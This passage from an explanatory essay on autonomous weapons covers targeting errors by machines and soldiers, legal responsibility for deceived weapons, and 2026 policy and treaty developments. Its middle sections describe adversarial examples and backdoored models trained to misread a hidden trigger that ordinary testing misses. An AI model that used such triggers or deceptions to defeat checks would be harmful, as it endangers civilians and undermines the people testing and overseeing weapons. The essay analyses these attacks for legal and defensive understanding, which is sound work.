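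That reply works because the building is itself a military objective. If the commander sent the same drone to search a residential street for fighters, there would be no such objective, and the status of each person it selected would be in question. In the first town example, most of them would be civilians. Wood's own principles would probably rule out that use, since they forbid sending a weapon where its known errors make it indiscriminate.

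The argument also depends on an error rate that the commander can trust. If the drone wrongly shot twice as many civilians as its tests suggested, it would kill practically every civilian in the building and lose most of its advantage over the bomb. Wood requires a weapon to be predictable enough for the particular mission. But a test on familiar pictures cannot establish that a weapon will be predictable enough in a new place, as Maven's move from Afghanistan to the Philippines showed.

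### Machines and frightened soldiers

Trabucco and Heller object that opponents of these weapons compare them with an ideal soldier. They describe an incident in Afghanistan in which American soldiers, in an area where there had been earlier attacks, saw a group of people cutting grass with metal sickles. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns and assumed the women were men because the women had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one woman and injured four people aged between six and seventeen.

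The soldiers relied on location, clothing and the objects in people's hands, cues that a classifier might also learn. People make such errors more often under stress. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and time pressure all impair performance. A gunner who expects the enemy is also more likely to identify an unknown vehicle as hostile. In one experiment that Trabucco and Heller cite, people who held a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

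Machines do not tire or fear for their lives. The roboticist Ron Arkin, whose arguments Trabucco and Heller summarise, considers this a decisive advantage. A soldier who waits to see whether a stranger is holding a rifle may die, but an army could have a machine wait and move closer, even if the machine might be destroyed. This is the best argument for machines under the doubt rule, because an army could give people the benefit of the doubt at much less risk to its own soldiers. But the army would have to program the machines to wait and accept losing some of them, even though they are expensive.

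Arkin also expects machines to avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency to ignore information that contradicts what one expects. Trabucco and Heller write that a machine won't assume a vehicle is military just because it expects to find the enemy. Machines lack fear, but they do acquire expectations from their training, and the vision-language models that reported four legs on five-legged dogs are evidence that these expectations can override what an image shows.

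Some figures in this debate are less informative than they look. Friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War, or 77%. That share is so high partly because the Iraqis destroyed so few, and it does not show how often gunners misidentified vehicles. On the other side, Trabucco and Heller cite a security system that identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy. A doorway is a controlled setting, and the figure alone doesn't show how many unarmed people the system flags.

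A model's errors also spread more widely than a soldier's. A tired soldier's misjudgement affects one patrol, while a fault in a model recurs in every weapon that uses that model until somebody notices and corrects it. But the model is easier to correct, since an army can update a thousand machines more reliably than it can retrain as many soldiers.

Trabucco and Heller propose breaking each legal rule into tasks, such as recognising a truck, that it is civilian, and that its load is building material. Researchers would then measure how well machines and soldiers do each task, and how much either could improve. Trabucco and Heller do not conclude that machines are better now, and when they wrote, nobody had made such a comparison systematically. The comparison between Maven and human analysts covers only a small part of what they propose, because the analysts were not under fire and the test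 was about objects.

Trabucco and Heller argue that if machines proved better than people at telling combatants from civilians, a ban would mean choosing more deaths so that people could do the killing. Someone who objects to machines killing on grounds of dignity can accept this and still favour a ban. For everyone else, whether to support a ban depends on how well the machines perform in unfamiliar settings, and few measurements of that exist.

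### Deceiving the machine on purpose

Error rates are measured in tests where nobody is trying to cause errors, but in war an enemy has every reason to cause them. Amoroso and colleagues point to adversarial examples that made networks label school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. In another experiment, researchers used a cheap projector to change the light on a stop sign, and a program classified it as a speed limit sign. Methods of this kind do not require access to the weapon's software.

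An enemy with some access to the training pictures can tamper with them. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) describes models that have been trained to misread a particular trigger but otherwise work normally. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the flaw, because the testers don't know the trigger. If a whole fleet uses the same model, every weapon in it has the same weakness.

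Amoroso and colleagues conclude that a person should remain in control as a "fail-safe", even if machines some day make fewer errors on average. People are well suited to catching these particular errors, since a school bus with an altered pattern still looks like a school bus to them. But they need to see the scene itself and have time to look, and people often defer to a machine's advice. Reading the model's explanation is no substitute for looking at the scene. In one experiment, a program labeled a truck correctly in a slightly altered picture, but the alteration made its explanation refer only to the cloudy sky.

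### Who is responsible for a redirected attack

Suppose an enemy hands out bags with a pattern that makes an autonomous weapon classify them as rifles, and the weapon fires into a market. The law of war allows ruses such as camouflage and false signals. When a ruse causes a bomb to hit the wrong target, the side that dropped it normally remains the attacker and has all of an attacker's duties. Kwik argues that responsibility should pass to the deceiver if the deceiver intended the violence or could foresee it. The table applies this test to deceivers with different aims.

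| What the deceiver wants the weapon to do | Does the deception count as an attack by the deceiver? |
|---|---|
| Fire on its owner's forces | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its fire on anything but the deceiver's troops | Yes, if injury or damage is foreseeable |
| Overlook the deceiver's troops | Probably not, though a serious loss of military capacity might qualify |
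| Make errors of any kind | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

A deceiver who hands out the bags knowing that the weapon guards that market would therefore be the attacker, and would have to spare civilians and weigh the expected harm. Someone who corrupts training pictures without knowing where or when the enemy will use the weapon probably would not be the attacker.

The Oslo Manual, a 2020 expert restatement of the law, is more lenient towards the deceiver. It leaves the attacker's duties with the weapon's owner when the deceiver merely foresees that the weapon will fire indiscriminately. Kwik disagrees because the owner often has no way to detect the pattern before the weapon fires. If the deceiver had no duty to protect civilians, often nobody with that duty would be able to fulfil it.

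The owner still has some duties in either case, including monitoring the weapon, stepping in when it endangers civilians and making it hard to deceive. Kwik limits these duties to deceptions that the owner could foresee and identify. Testing therefore matters legally, because an armed force whose own tests had shown that a model ignores shape and relies on a surface pattern could hardly claim that it was unable to foresee an enemy exploiting this.

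A pattern might also make a weapon classify soldiers as civilians or Red Cross staff. Pretending to have protected status in order to attack is perfidy, which the law forbids. Kwik leans towards the view that only a person can be the victim of perfidy, since a machine just executes its program. On that view, it would matter whether an operator saw the false label and called off the attack because of it. Others could reasonably argue that the weapon stands in for its owner.

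Proving any of this would be hard. The test depends on what the deceiver knew, and the weapon's owner probably holds most of the technical evidence. Amoroso and colleagues support a proposal that would help, in which each weapon would automatically record how people had exercised control over every attack, and an international body could request the records if it suspected a violation.

### The rules at the end of 2026

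The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department reissued in January 2023. It requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't set a fixed level or require a person to approve each target, so a commander's decision to send an autonomous weapon into a particular area can count as the human judgment.

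The AI company Anthropic wanted a stricter limit for its model, Claude. Its terms for national security customers ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused, and in March he declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

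Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

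The appeals court ruled on procurement and national security, so its decision doesn't settle whether a machine can comply with the principle of distinction. That question matters to the dispute because under an "any lawful use" clause, the law of war becomes the main limit on how the military uses a model, and lawyers disagree about what that law allows.

International talks have not produced a clearer limit. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, met in Geneva in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that, before the meeting, 50 states led by Ireland had called for an expert group to negotiate a draft treaty on autonomous weapons during 2027. The United States largely preferred to let each state set its own controls in line with existing law. By the middle of the conference,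 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument.

Decisions under the convention need consensus, so the majority could not outvote the others. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker during the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), confirms that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves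 to binding rules.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. A single state could still block binding rules in 2028, and Løvold concludes that governments that want such rules will have to pursue them outside the convention.
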